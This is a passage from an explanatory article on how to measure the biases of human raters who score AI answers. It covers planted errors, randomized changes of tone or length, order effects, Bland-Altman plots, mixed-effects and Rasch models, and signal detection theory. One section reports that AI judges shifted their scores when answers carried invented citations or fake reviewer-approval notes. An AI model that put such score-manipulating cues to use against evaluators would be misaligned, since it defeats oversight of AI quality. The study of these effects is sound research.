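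An expert who scores all 50 answers also links the groups, but a separate expert for each group does not, because the experts may differ in severity. Randomly assigning answers to the groups is a weaker substitute, since it makes the two sets equally good on average but any particular split can still be uneven. Researchers who leave gaps in the ratings on purpose (planned missing data) have to keep these links.

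### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid needing an expert score for each item by inserting mistakes into good answers and recording them. They then mix the altered answers with unaltered ones and count how often raters object. If every rater misses the same planted mistake, the miss is a common item error that noise in expert labels cannot explain.

OpenAI used this method in 2024 to train and test CriticGPT, a language model that criticises code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. They caught substantially fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did.

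The paper also used natural bugs that earlier raters had reported. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average, partly because the contractors had to check that an AI critic sometimes missed them. The natural bugs were easier to find, since a person had already caught every one. Neither set represents the natural errors that people overlook, which matter most for shared bias.

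In a second round, Dong and colleagues showed their 12 raters the AI system's score and reasoning for each video and criterion, after planting errors by moving some scores up or down by at least two points. They discarded 8 of the 34 altered scores because the right score was unclear or required outside knowledge. That left 9 scores that were too high and 17 that were too low, with 80 unaltered scores for comparison. Raters had been warned that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the unaltered scores. The share of errors they caught rose from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors.

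Planting errors that inflate some scores and deflate others helps to distinguish generous raters from inattentive ones. An inattentive rater misses both kinds equally, while a generous rater is more likely to miss the inflated scores. These raters caught 51% of the inflated scores and 40% of the deflated ones, so there is no sign of generosity, but 9 inflated and 17 deflated scores are too few to rule it out.

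The catch rate and the false alarm rate are more informative than a single average, because the average depends on how many errors the researchers plant. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, raters who miss 56% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct scores have a shared bias of +0.23 when half of the scores are wrong, but only +0.03 when a fifth are wrong. The catch rate also depends on what counts as catching an error. The raters revised their own scores for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the unaltered scores, so their final scores would have shown much less of what they had noticed.

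The number of *different* errors in a study limits what it can establish. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to the summary in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Recruiting 200 physicians would give a more precise miss rate for these four errors, but it wouldn't show how physicians handle other errors.

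Planted errors can give a misleading measure of how well an automated checker works. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A study that only inserted mistakes would not have discovered this weakness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that criticised every sentence could have scored well.

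*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted errors with real ones. The AI systems it studies answer questions by writing database queries, and a scoring system withholds doubtful answers. Checks that relied on an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the scoring system as a whole withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the AI had produced by itself. Between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered answers were also withheld, so part of the success with planted errors came from a general tendency to withhold answers. Human raters may differ, but the comparison is a good reason to test them on some real errors too.

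### Changing one feature at random

Researchers can also change something about an answer that should not affect its score, such as its tone, and see whether the scores change. In the running example, the laboratory could write a plain and a confident version of each of the 50 answers. Each rater sees one version of every answer, chosen at random. If the confident versions score 0.6 points higher on average, the confident tone adds 0.6 points of bias. Calculating the effect separately for each rater shows whether the raters share it. Researchers can test for position bias in the same way, by swapping the order of paired answers.

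This design cannot measure the overall level of bias, because equal generosity to both versions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. It also detects bias only toward the features the researchers chose to vary. The change must not affect the answer's quality, but added words may make an answer clearer, and a real citation gives the reader evidence.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that last requirement with human raters in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They mainly studied AI judges, whose scores they tried to shift with seven kinds of change, including added words, emotional language, invented citations and notes such as "96% of previous reviewers rated this response as high-quality". For length and tone, six computer science graduate students compared altered answers with the originals. There were 250 pairs for each kind of change, and three students rated each pair.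 The students rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equivalent.

Xu and colleagues used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, because a small or noisy study often finds no significant difference from 3 even when one exists. The test succeeds only if the data show that the true mean is above 2.70 and below 3.30. The eight means lay between 2.94 and 3.02, and all passed. Three students per change then compared another 250 pairs each for reviewers' approval, citations, the author's identity and claims of careful revision. Those means lay between 2.96 and 3.04 and also passed. By contrast, one small AI judge lowered its scores by an average of 1.56 points on a 10-point scale when a note said that most reviewers disliked the answer.

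These results don't show that people are immune to such cues. The students saw both versions side by side, so they could see that only a note had changed and discount it. A rater who sees one version, and can't tell whether the answer is correct, might reasonably take the reviewers' opinion into account. The tests also treated the pairs as the sample, so they don't show that six other students, or raters who aren't computer scientists, would judge the same way. A mean of 3 can also hide opposite reactions. In 6.3% of individual ratings, students judged the overall quality of an answer with altered length to be worse. The equivalence margin is also wide. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same fraction of the range would be 0.75 points, nearly the whole bias of the four raters. However, the means that Xu and colleagues observed were well within the margin.

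### Blinding, order and memory

All these designs depend on raters not knowing the expert's score, one another's scores or which answers contain planted errors. Dubois and colleagues add that raters should not know the output of the tool under test or the result the researchers expect. McAleese and colleagues also hid the source of each critique. This precaution makes sense because contractors typically rated critiques they had written themselves higher than independent raters did.

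The person who sets the reference needs blinding too. In the study by Dong and colleagues, one researcher set it after reading the raters' scores, their discussion and the AI system's comments. The AI system's scores differed from this reference by 0.55 points on average, and from a consensus of the human raters by 0.85. The AI system's comments may have influenced the researcher, or the system may have been right where the raters were wrong, as with meiosis. An expert who hadn't seen those comments could have helped to determine which explanation was correct.

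Earlier items also influence later scores. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed online workers ten circles, one after another, and asked them to rate the size of each relative to the whole set. Five large circles received an average score of 8.99 out of 10 when they followed five small ones, but 6.78 when they followed the same five large ones. Some of this gap is justified, because the workers judged size relative to the set, and the sets differed. But the workers who saw the large circles twice gave them 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second. The circles and the set were the same both times, so only the order can explain the drop.

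This is a contrast effect, in which an item looks worse after a better one. The opposite, assimilation, pulls a score towards the previous one. Wang and Pananjady also found that workers scored cautiously at the start, when they didn't yet know what was coming, and spread their scores out later. Better memory would not necessarily help. In another experiment, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them gave scores that contradicted this.

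If all raters see the answers in the same order, they make similar order errors on the same answers, which look like common item error. If the expert uses that order too, some of the effect cancels unnoticed. Each rater and each expert should get a separate random order. This turns most of the order effect into noise, but with four raters, three may still see a good answer right after a brilliant one by chance. Researchers can reduce the risk by giving half the raters the reverse order, starting with a few practice answers that don't count, and recording each answer's position to check for drift.

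Another problem with repeated ratings is that raters remember their earlier scores. Suppose the four raters remember and repeat their first score for half of the answers. The variance of the differences between first and second scores falls from 2 to 1, so the estimate of occasion noise falls from 1 to 0.5 and the estimate of rater-by-item error rises from 2 to 2.5. A longer gap, a new order and other answers in between make this less likely, but over a longer gap raters also learn and change their standards. When Dong and colleagues had their raters score again with the AI system's comments in view, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group scored again without the comments, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

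## How is bias estimated from numerical scores?

The simplest estimate of a rater's bias is the mean signed error. It was +1.4 for rater A, +0.2 for B, +0.9 for C and +0.7 for D, an average of +0.8. But these means can hide a pattern, such as a rater being generous to weak answers and harsh on strong ones. The differences between raters are also partly due to chance, because each mean comes from only 50 answers.

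### Plotting the errors

Medical researchers face the same task when they compare two instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Although the two meters' readings of 17 people had a correlation of 0.94, the differences between them had a mean of −2.1 litres per minute and a standard deviation of 38.8. One meter could therefore read 80 litres per minute below the other or 76 above it, when most people's readings were between 350 and 660.

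Constant bias does not affect a correlation. If rater A added another point to every score and no score hit the top of the scale, A's mean signed error would rise from +1.4 to +2.4, but A's correlation with the expert would stay the same.

Bland and Altman proposed a different plot, which is now standard in medicine. It shows the difference between the two scores for each item on the vertical axis and their mean on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line marks the mean difference, which is the estimated bias. Two more lines, the *limits of agreement*, lie two standard deviations above and below it. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between these limits. Rater A's limits are −2.6 and +5.4. If a laboratory subtracted the estimated bias of 1.4 from all of A's scores, a single score could still be four points off.

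The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items. For A this is 2/√50, or 0.28, so a 95% confidence interval for A's bias runs from about +0.8 to +2.0. This interval gives no information about other raters.

Each difference between a rater's score and the expert's includes the expert's noise, so wide limits of agreement don't prove that the rater is erratic. Bland and Altman note that even a perfect new method will disagree with a noisy old one, and they recommend taking two measurements with each method. In their comparison of two meters, repeated readings show that the meters' noise accounts for about two-fifths of the variance in the differences.

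### A constant shift or a compressed scale

A rater with a constant shift adds the same amount to every answer. A rater with a compressed scale overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones, perhaps out of reluctance to give extreme scores. One equation covers both:

score = α + β × quality + noise

The bias on an answer of quality x is then α + (β − 1)x. If β is 1, the bias is α everywhere. If β is less than 1, the bias falls as quality rises. Here are two pools of raters with the same bias on an average answer of quality 6:

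| True quality of the answer | Constant shift (α = 0.8, β = 1) | Compressed scale (α = 3.2, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| 6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 9 | +0.8 | −0.4 |

Both pools have a mean signed error of +0.8 when the answers average 6. If the laboratory later tests a better AI model whose answers average 9, the first pool's bias is still +0.8 but the second pool's is −0.4. Compression also affects comparisons between AI models, where a constant shift would cancel. With a β of 0.6, raters score a two-point improvement in quality as an improvement of 1.2.

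Some compression is unavoidable on a scale with a maximum score of 10, because a rater who adds 1.4 points to most answers cannot add 1.4 to an answer that deserves a 10.

### How expert noise imitates compression

A plot of the signed errors against the expert's scores is an unreliable test for compression, because it slopes downwards even when raters don't compress the scale at all. The expert's scores are noisy, so the answers with the highest expert scores are partly those on which the expert was too generous. A rater who scores every answer at its true quality plus 0.8 will look harsher than they are on those answers, and more generous than they are on the answers that the expert scored too low.

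Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, give the size of this effect. With enough data, a regression of the rater's scores on the expert's scores has a slope of

β / (1 + expert noise variance / quality variance)

In the example, β is 1 and the slope is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. The raters' average error would be +1.4 on answers the expert scored three points below average and +0.2 on those scored three points above it, although their true bias is +0.8 on both.

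Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, illustrated the problem with 200 pairs of blood pressure measurements, one from the arm (the standard method) and one from the finger. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm measurement and +0.44 with the finger measurement. The first correlation suggests that the finger method compresses the scale, and the second suggests that it stretches it. The correlation with the average of the two measurements was +0.17, which suggests slight stretching. Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference against the average because the noise of the two methods then roughly cancels, if both are about equally noisy.

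That condition fails when the expert reference has almost no noise, as may be true for answers that can be checked. Taffé and colleagues simulated a noisy method with a β of 0.75 and compared it with an almost perfect one. The analysis based on the average of the two methods estimated β at 0.99, so it missed the compression. Regression on the precise method gave 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.91. The first analysis depends on which method's readings vary more. It failed because noise widened the spread of the noisy method's readings by almost as much as compression had narrowed it.

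Taffé and colleagues suggest plotting against the reference only if the variance in true quality is at least 100 times the reference's noise variance. In the example it is only four times as large. If the laboratory knew the expert's noise variance, it could correct the slope by dividing the observed 0.6 by 0.8. The corrected slope of 0.75 would mean there was some real compression, though less than it seemed. But having the expert score the same answers twice would reveal only occasion noise, not the expert's lasting quirks.

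With a second expert, the laboratory can run a simpler check. It calculates the raters' errors against one expert's scores and plots those errors against the other expert's scores. If the two experts' mistakes are independent, expert noise can make a real downward slope look flatter, but it can no longer create one.

### Separating leniency from luck

The four raters' means would differ somewhat even if all four were equally lenient. A *mixed-effects model* estimates how much of the spread is real. With one rating per rater and answer, the model for the signed error of rater r on item i is

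eᵣᵢ = b + ℓᵣ + cᵢ + uᵣᵢ

The first three terms are the shared bias, individual leniency and common item error from the earlier equation, except that cᵢ now also includes the noise of a single expert. The last term, uᵣᵢ, combines rater-by-item error and occasion noise. The shared bias is a *fixed effect*, a single unknown number. The leniencies and item errors are *random effects*, which the model treats as draws from zero-mean distributions whose variances it estimates.

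The leniency variance can be worked out by hand. The squared leniencies of the four raters add up to 0.74, so the estimated population variance of their means is 0.74/3, or 0.247. Each mean also contains the noise of 50 ratings. Single ratings have a noise variance of 4, so the mean of 50 has a noise variance of 4/50 = 0.08. Subtracting this leaves the variance due to leniency:

0.247 − 0.08 = 0.167

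The square root is about 0.41, so another rater from the same population would typically have a bias about 0.41 points above or below the shared bias. This estimate of the spread is rough because it comes from only four raters.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive the same estimate from the *mean squares* that statistical software reports. The mean square between raters is 50 times the variance of their means, or 12.33, and the residual mean square is 4. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 50 gives 0.167 again. Their ratio, 3.1, can be used to test whether the raters are equally lenient. If they were, chance would produce a ratio this large in about 3% of studies.

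Subtracting 4/50 assumes that the raters share no errors on particular answers. If 1 of the 4 units of error variance comes from such shared errors or from noise in the expert scores, it shifts all four raters' means equally and adds nothing to the differences between them. The correct subtraction is then 3/50, which leaves a variance of 0.187 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A mixed-effects model makes this adjustment automatically because it estimates the shared error on each answer separately.

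The model also moves each rater's estimated leniency towards zero, an adjustment known as *shrinkage*. Only 0.167 of the 0.247 reflects leniency, so the model multiplies each rater's deviation by 0.167/0.247, or 0.68. Rater A's estimated leniency falls from +0.6 to +0.41, because the rater who appears most lenient in a group probably appears so partly by chance. With only five answers per rater, the noise variance of each mean would be 0.8 and the multiplier only 0.17, so the model would attribute most of A's apparent leniency to chance.

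Before interpreting the results, the laboratory has to decide whether its raters are fixed or random. They are *fixed* if the conclusion concerns only these four people, for example because they will rate everything, and *random* if they represent a wider population. Liljequist and colleagues show that the estimated variance is 0.167 in both cases. If the raters are fixed, this variance describes the differences between the four people. If they are random, it describes the wider population, of which the laboratory has seen only four members.

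### When the estimated variance is negative

If the raters' means had been +0.9, +0.7, +0.9 and +0.7, their variance would be 0.013. Subtracting 0.08 would give −0.067, even though a variance cannot be negative. This happens because the four means are closer together than noise alone would usually make them.

Negative estimates are common in small pools. In a study of this size, about 60% of estimates would be negative if the raters were all equally lenient, and about 20% would be negative even if the true standard deviation of leniency were 0.41. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative intraclass correlation, which arises in the same way, simply an unfortunate estimate.

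Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. Readers should take this zero to mean only that the study detected no differences. Replacing only the negative estimates also makes the average over many studies too high.

A negative estimate may not be due to chance. For example, if a laboratory tells its raters to keep their average score near 7, their means will be almost identical however much they differ in leniency. The model assumes there is no such constraint on the means.

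### What generalizability theory adds

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, uses variance components to work out how reliable scores are. It can also predict how reliable they would be with other numbers of raters, which makes it useful for planning. It has two main coefficients. For k raters who all score the same answers, they are

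generalizability coefficient = Q / (Q + U/k)

index of dependability = Q / (Q + L/k + U/k)

where Q is the variance in the answers' quality, L is the leniency variance and U is the variance of the remaining noise. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings. It leaves out leniency because a generous rater who scores every answer doesn't change their order. The index of dependability is for decisions that depend on the score itself, such as whether an answer passes. With Q = 4, L = 0.167, U = 4 and four raters, the coefficients are 0.80 and 0.79. They are almost equal because the raters differ much less in leniency than they do on particular answers.

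*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that human essay raters differed more in average strictness than AI raters did. With two writing tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was still higher for the humans (0.81) than for the AI raters (0.71). This coefficient excludes differences in average strictness but is lowered by disagreements about particular writers, which were larger among the AI raters.

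Neither coefficient includes the shared bias. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every rater's bias leaves all the mean squares unchanged. Our four raters would have coefficients of 0.80 and 0.79 whether their shared bias was +0.8, zero or −2.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A mixed-effects model for scores treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, and it can predict a score of 11 on a ten-point scale. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, avoids both problems by predicting the probability of each possible score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. For answer i, criterion j, rater r and score k, their version is

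log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − δⱼ − ρᵣ − τᵣₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. The ratio Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁ is the odds of the higher score. The model adds and subtracts terms on the scale of the log of these odds, which is measured in *logits*.

| Parameter | Meaning | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| θᵢ | Quality of the answer | Higher scores become more likely |
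| δⱼ | Difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence | High scores on this criterion become rarer |
| ρᵣ | Severity of the rater | The rater gives lower scores |
| τᵣₖ | Threshold between scores k − 1 and k for this rater | The rater takes the step up to score k less readily |

Suppose a rater with zero severity is equally likely to give an answer a 7 or an 8, because the answer's quality exactly balances the criterion and the threshold between the two scores. A rater with a severity of −0.5 then has log-odds of +0.5 for the 8 over the 7, and chooses the 8 in 62% of the cases in which the score is one of the two. A rater with a severity of +0.5 chooses it in 38%. The same difference in severity hardly changes the expected score for an excellent answer, because both raters almost always give it a 10.

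The thresholds show how a rater uses the scale. Someone who avoids extreme scores gives a 10 only to a superb answer and a 0 only to a dreadful one, so their thresholds lie far apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this tendency by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. But a scale from 0 to 10 has ten thresholds, so giving each of four raters a separate set means estimating 40 thresholds from only 200 ratings. With few raters it is safer to let them share one set, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for raters of summaries.

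Thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no consistent order, so some steps towards "strongly agree" were easier to take than the steps before them. The models still agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 for the question about violence.

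The standard model assumes that each rater is equally severe towards all answers, that this severity does not change over time, and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews extensions that relax such assumptions but require more parameters. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of AI model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The AI models were more likely than their overall severity would predict to label a comment as hate speech, but generally less likely to agree that it dehumanised people or called for violence.

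### Why shared bias needs an anchor

Rasch severities have no natural zero because, as in Hardy's model of lesson ratings, raising every answer's quality and every rater's severity by the same amount changes no prediction. Researchers therefore fix the zero by convention, often by setting the raters' average severity to zero. Expressed in points instead of logits, the severities of A to D would then be −0.6, +0.6, −0.1 and +0.1. These severities omit the shared bias of +0.8 because the model has added it to the quality of the answers.

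Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares raters with one another, from an external one, which compares them with a criterion such as expert scores. He classes the many-facet Rasch model and generalizability theory as internal. They become external only after researchers have linked the scale to something outside the pool of raters.

One way to do this is to enter the expert as a fifth rater. The mean signed errors are +1.4, +0.2, +0.9 and +0.7 for the four raters and 0 for the expert, which average 0.64. With the zero set at that average, the expert's severity is +0.64 and the four raters' average severity is −0.16. The gap of 0.8 is the shared bias, and it would be the same wherever the zero was set. But four raters who are misled by the same fluent answers can outvote the expert, as they did in the latent class model. The overall gap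 is still correct, but it is hard to tell which answers produce it.

Alternatively, researchers can *anchor* the answers, which means fixing their quality at values from an outside source, here the expert, and estimating only the raters' parameters. The expert's scores alone then determine the quality values, so any noise in those scores is treated as a real difference in quality. With a single expert, this can produce the false compression described above.

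Sachdeva and Boudol anchored their nine AI models to a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they were more likely to rate content as hateful. A statistical model fitted to their ratings alone could have shown only how the nine compared with each other. Because the anchor was a large pool of ordinary raters, the result shows that the AI models differed from people, not that they were wrong.

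Rater severities cannot be compared directly between two pools with separate scales. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, for example, fits one model to human raters and another to AI raters. Each model has its own zero for severity, so we cannot tell from the severities alone which group is harsher.

### A reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study of AI-written summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper treats as 19 systems. Most were AI models, but one was a set of human-written summaries and another copied each article's first three sentences. The data contain 6,312 ratings.

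At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured with a form of kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. On accuracy, 68.5% of the paired scores were identical, but kappa was only moderate because most raters gave so many sevens that they would often have agreed by chance.

Most raters had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Among the AI systems, a model called T5 had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than all the other systems and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that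 lenient raters had made some systems look better than they were and severe raters had made others look worse.

The differences between raters are more convincing than the new ranking. According to the paper, most raters scored the summaries from all 19 systems for each article they rated. A lenient rater would therefore have raised every system's average by about the same amount. That should leave the ranking mostly unchanged, so a large change needs another explanation.

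Some of the changes in rank may come from differences between the scales on which the systems were measured. A model that included the system as a facet would have put all 19 systems on one scale, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate it because the data did not determine its parameters uniquely. They instead fitted a separate model to each system and describe no step that links the 19 scales. Suppose only two raters scored a particular system and both were harsh. Their scores would agree, so a model fitted to that system alone would estimate low quality for the summaries rather than high severity for the raters. A rater's severity also varied from system to system in these results, and without an outside standard such variation is hard to tell apart from differences in quality.

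Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They leave open whether the many sevens reflect excellent summaries or raters who couldn't tell the difference. An expert's scores for a few dozen of the summaries would help settle this.

### Essay raters in Slovenia

A much larger study shows how much error remains after researchers remove differences in leniency. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving examination between 2010 and 2014. The 221 raters were secondary school teachers. Two of them scored each essay from 0 to 50, and the student received the average. If the two scores were more than ten points apart, a third rater decided.

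Zupanc and Štrumbelj treat an essay's quality as unknown instead of using senior raters' scores as the truth. They warn that a noisy reference can make raters seem to avoid extreme scores when they don't. In their model, a teacher's score is the essay's true quality plus the teacher's bias plus noise, rounded to a whole number between 0 and 50. This needs far fewer parameters than a Rasch model with 50 thresholds per rater. The model is *Bayesian*, meaning it combines the data with prior assumptions to produce a probability distribution for each unknown. Like the mixed-effects model, it shrinks extreme estimates towards the average.

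With the fitted model they simulated how far an essay's score would lie from its true quality, first with the raters' estimated biases and then without them:

| Raters per essay | Median error in points | Median error without bias | Error reached by a tenth of essays | The same without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 4 | 3.33 |

Under the existing system of two raters, a tenth of essays received a score at least five points from their true quality. Removing the biases would lower the five points to four, as would adding a third rater. Most of the error was noise, and the share of noise is even larger in the running example, where removing individual leniency from single ratings would lower their variance only from 4.167 to 4.

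However, the "bias" in this study is what we have called individual leniency. The model forces the raters' biases to add up to zero, because otherwise it could not separate them from the quality of the essays. Zupanc and Štrumbelj defend this by arguing that it makes no sense to call the consensus of all raters biased. That is reasonable for an examination in which the teachers' consensus is the standard. But a laboratory that compares ratings of AI answers with an expert reference wants to measure the raters' average bias, which this model assumes is zero.

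Each teacher's average score minus the average of all teachers came close to the full model's estimate of that teacher's leniency, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.94 depending on the year. Even though the typical teacher scored around 100 essays a year, the standard error of such an average was between half a point and one point on the 50-point scale.

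## How is bias estimated from categories and pairwise choices?

Many people who rate AI answers accept or reject each one, or choose the better of two, instead of scoring them. Counting acceptances as 1 and rejections as 0 still gives a mean signed error, but, as with planted errors, it depends on the mix of good and bad answers.

### The confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* lists, for each expert verdict, how often the rater gives each possible verdict. Suppose rater A judges 100 answers, of which the expert considers 50 good and 50 bad:

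| Expert's verdict | A accepts | A rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 20% |
| Bad | 40% | 60% |

A accepts 60 answers and the expert accepts 50, so A's mean signed error is +0.10. With a different mix of answers, the average can even change sign:

| Share of good answers | Share A accepts | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | +0.28 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.10 |
| 80% | 72% | −0.08 |

In the last row, A looks severe because there are many good answers to reject by mistake and few bad ones to accept by mistake. A mean signed error of zero can be just as misleading. If good and bad answers are equally common, a rater who accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones has a mean signed error of zero but gets 40% of the verdicts wrong.

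Bias in verdicts is therefore a pattern of errors that one number can't describe. With two possible verdicts, it takes two numbers, since each row of the matrix adds up to 100%. With three, such as "first answer better", "tie" and "second answer better", it takes six. A full matrix for scores from 0 to 10 would take 110, far too many to estimate from 50 answers.

### Ability and leniency

A may accept bad answers because A can't tell that they are bad or because A gives doubtful answers the benefit of the doubt. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes between these explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory. Each answer gives the rater an impression of its quality, and the rater accepts the answer if that impression is above a personal threshold. Good answers make a better impression on average than bad ones, but the two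 distributions of impressions overlap. The theory usually assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation.

The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d prime"). It measures how well the rater can tell good answers from bad. The distance from the midpoint between the means to the rater's threshold is *c*. A negative c means that the threshold is low, so the rater tends to accept. If H is the share of good answers that the rater accepts and F is the share of bad ones,

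d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean, z(0.80) is 0.84. Similarly, z(0.40) is −0.25. A's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09, and A's c is −(0.84 − 0.25)/2, or about −0.29. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.)

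Three raters with A's ability but different thresholds would give these verdicts:

| c | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 80% | 40% |
| 0 | 71% | 29% |
| +0.29 | 60% | 20% |

A laboratory can ask a lenient rater to be stricter, but that won't help a rater who can't see the mistakes. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their threshold changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were losing their ability to see faults.

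*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used the same analysis to test a course on recognising AI-generated images. Analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while c moved by only 0.12 towards answering "AI", a shift small enough to be chance. Bias was a concern because the course showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often.

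A rater with a c of zero can still accept more or fewer answers than the expert. If only 20% of the answers are good, the rater in the middle row of the table accepts about 38% of all answers. This rater favours neither verdict but makes more mistakes on bad answers because there are more of them.

### Extreme rates and fluent mistakes

In a small study, a rater may well accept every good answer. H is then 1, z(1) is infinite, and neither d′ nor c is usable. A common solution is the *log-linear* correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, separately for good and bad answers. A rater who accepts 10 of 10 good answers and 4 of 10 bad ones gets an H of 10.5/11 and an F of 4.5/11, so d′ is 1.9 and c is −0.73. If the same rater accepts 40 of 40 and 16 of 40, d′ is 2.5 and c is −1.0. The raw rates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely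 from the number of answers.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared this correction with one that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. He simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of ability, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction always underestimated d′ on average, while the alternative could err in either direction and usually erred by more. The errors were worst for very lenient observers. When the true d′ was 1 and the observer accepted 95% of the items that deserved rejection, the alternative correction gave an average d′ of 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. A short study can therefore make a lenient rater look less able than they are.

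Hautus recommends collecting graded ratings, which provide several thresholds and make extreme rates easier to avoid. The raters in the running example scored answers from 0 to 10, so the laboratory could count every score of at least 5 as an acceptance, then every score of at least 6, and so on. Each cut-off gives another pair of H and F. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that one can also use these pairs to test the assumption of equal standard deviations, which isn't possible with accept-or-reject verdicts. If the assumption holds, a plot of z(H) against z(F) has a slope of 1.

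Letting raters express doubt also has a drawback. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied the log-linear correction to people's guesses about whether their online teammates were human or AI. Participants could also answer "not sure", but the analysis excluded those answers, so its d′ and c describe only the cases in which participants chose human or AI.

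A deeper problem with c is that it can make raters look lenient when they can't see the mistakes, as happened with the fluent bad answers from earlier. All raters accepted the 40 good answers and 30 of the 60 bad ones. With the log-linear correction, d′ is about 2.3 and c about −1.1, which looks like high ability combined with great leniency. But these raters rejected the 30 obviously bad answers and accepted the 30 fluent ones only because they couldn't see the mistakes. A stricter threshold would make them reject good answers just as readily as fluent bad ones. If we compare only those two groups, both acceptance rates are 100%, and most researchers would then set d′ to 0. A laboratory should therefore calculate d′ and c separately for different kinds of mistake wherever it has enough answers.

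### Showing each pair in both orders

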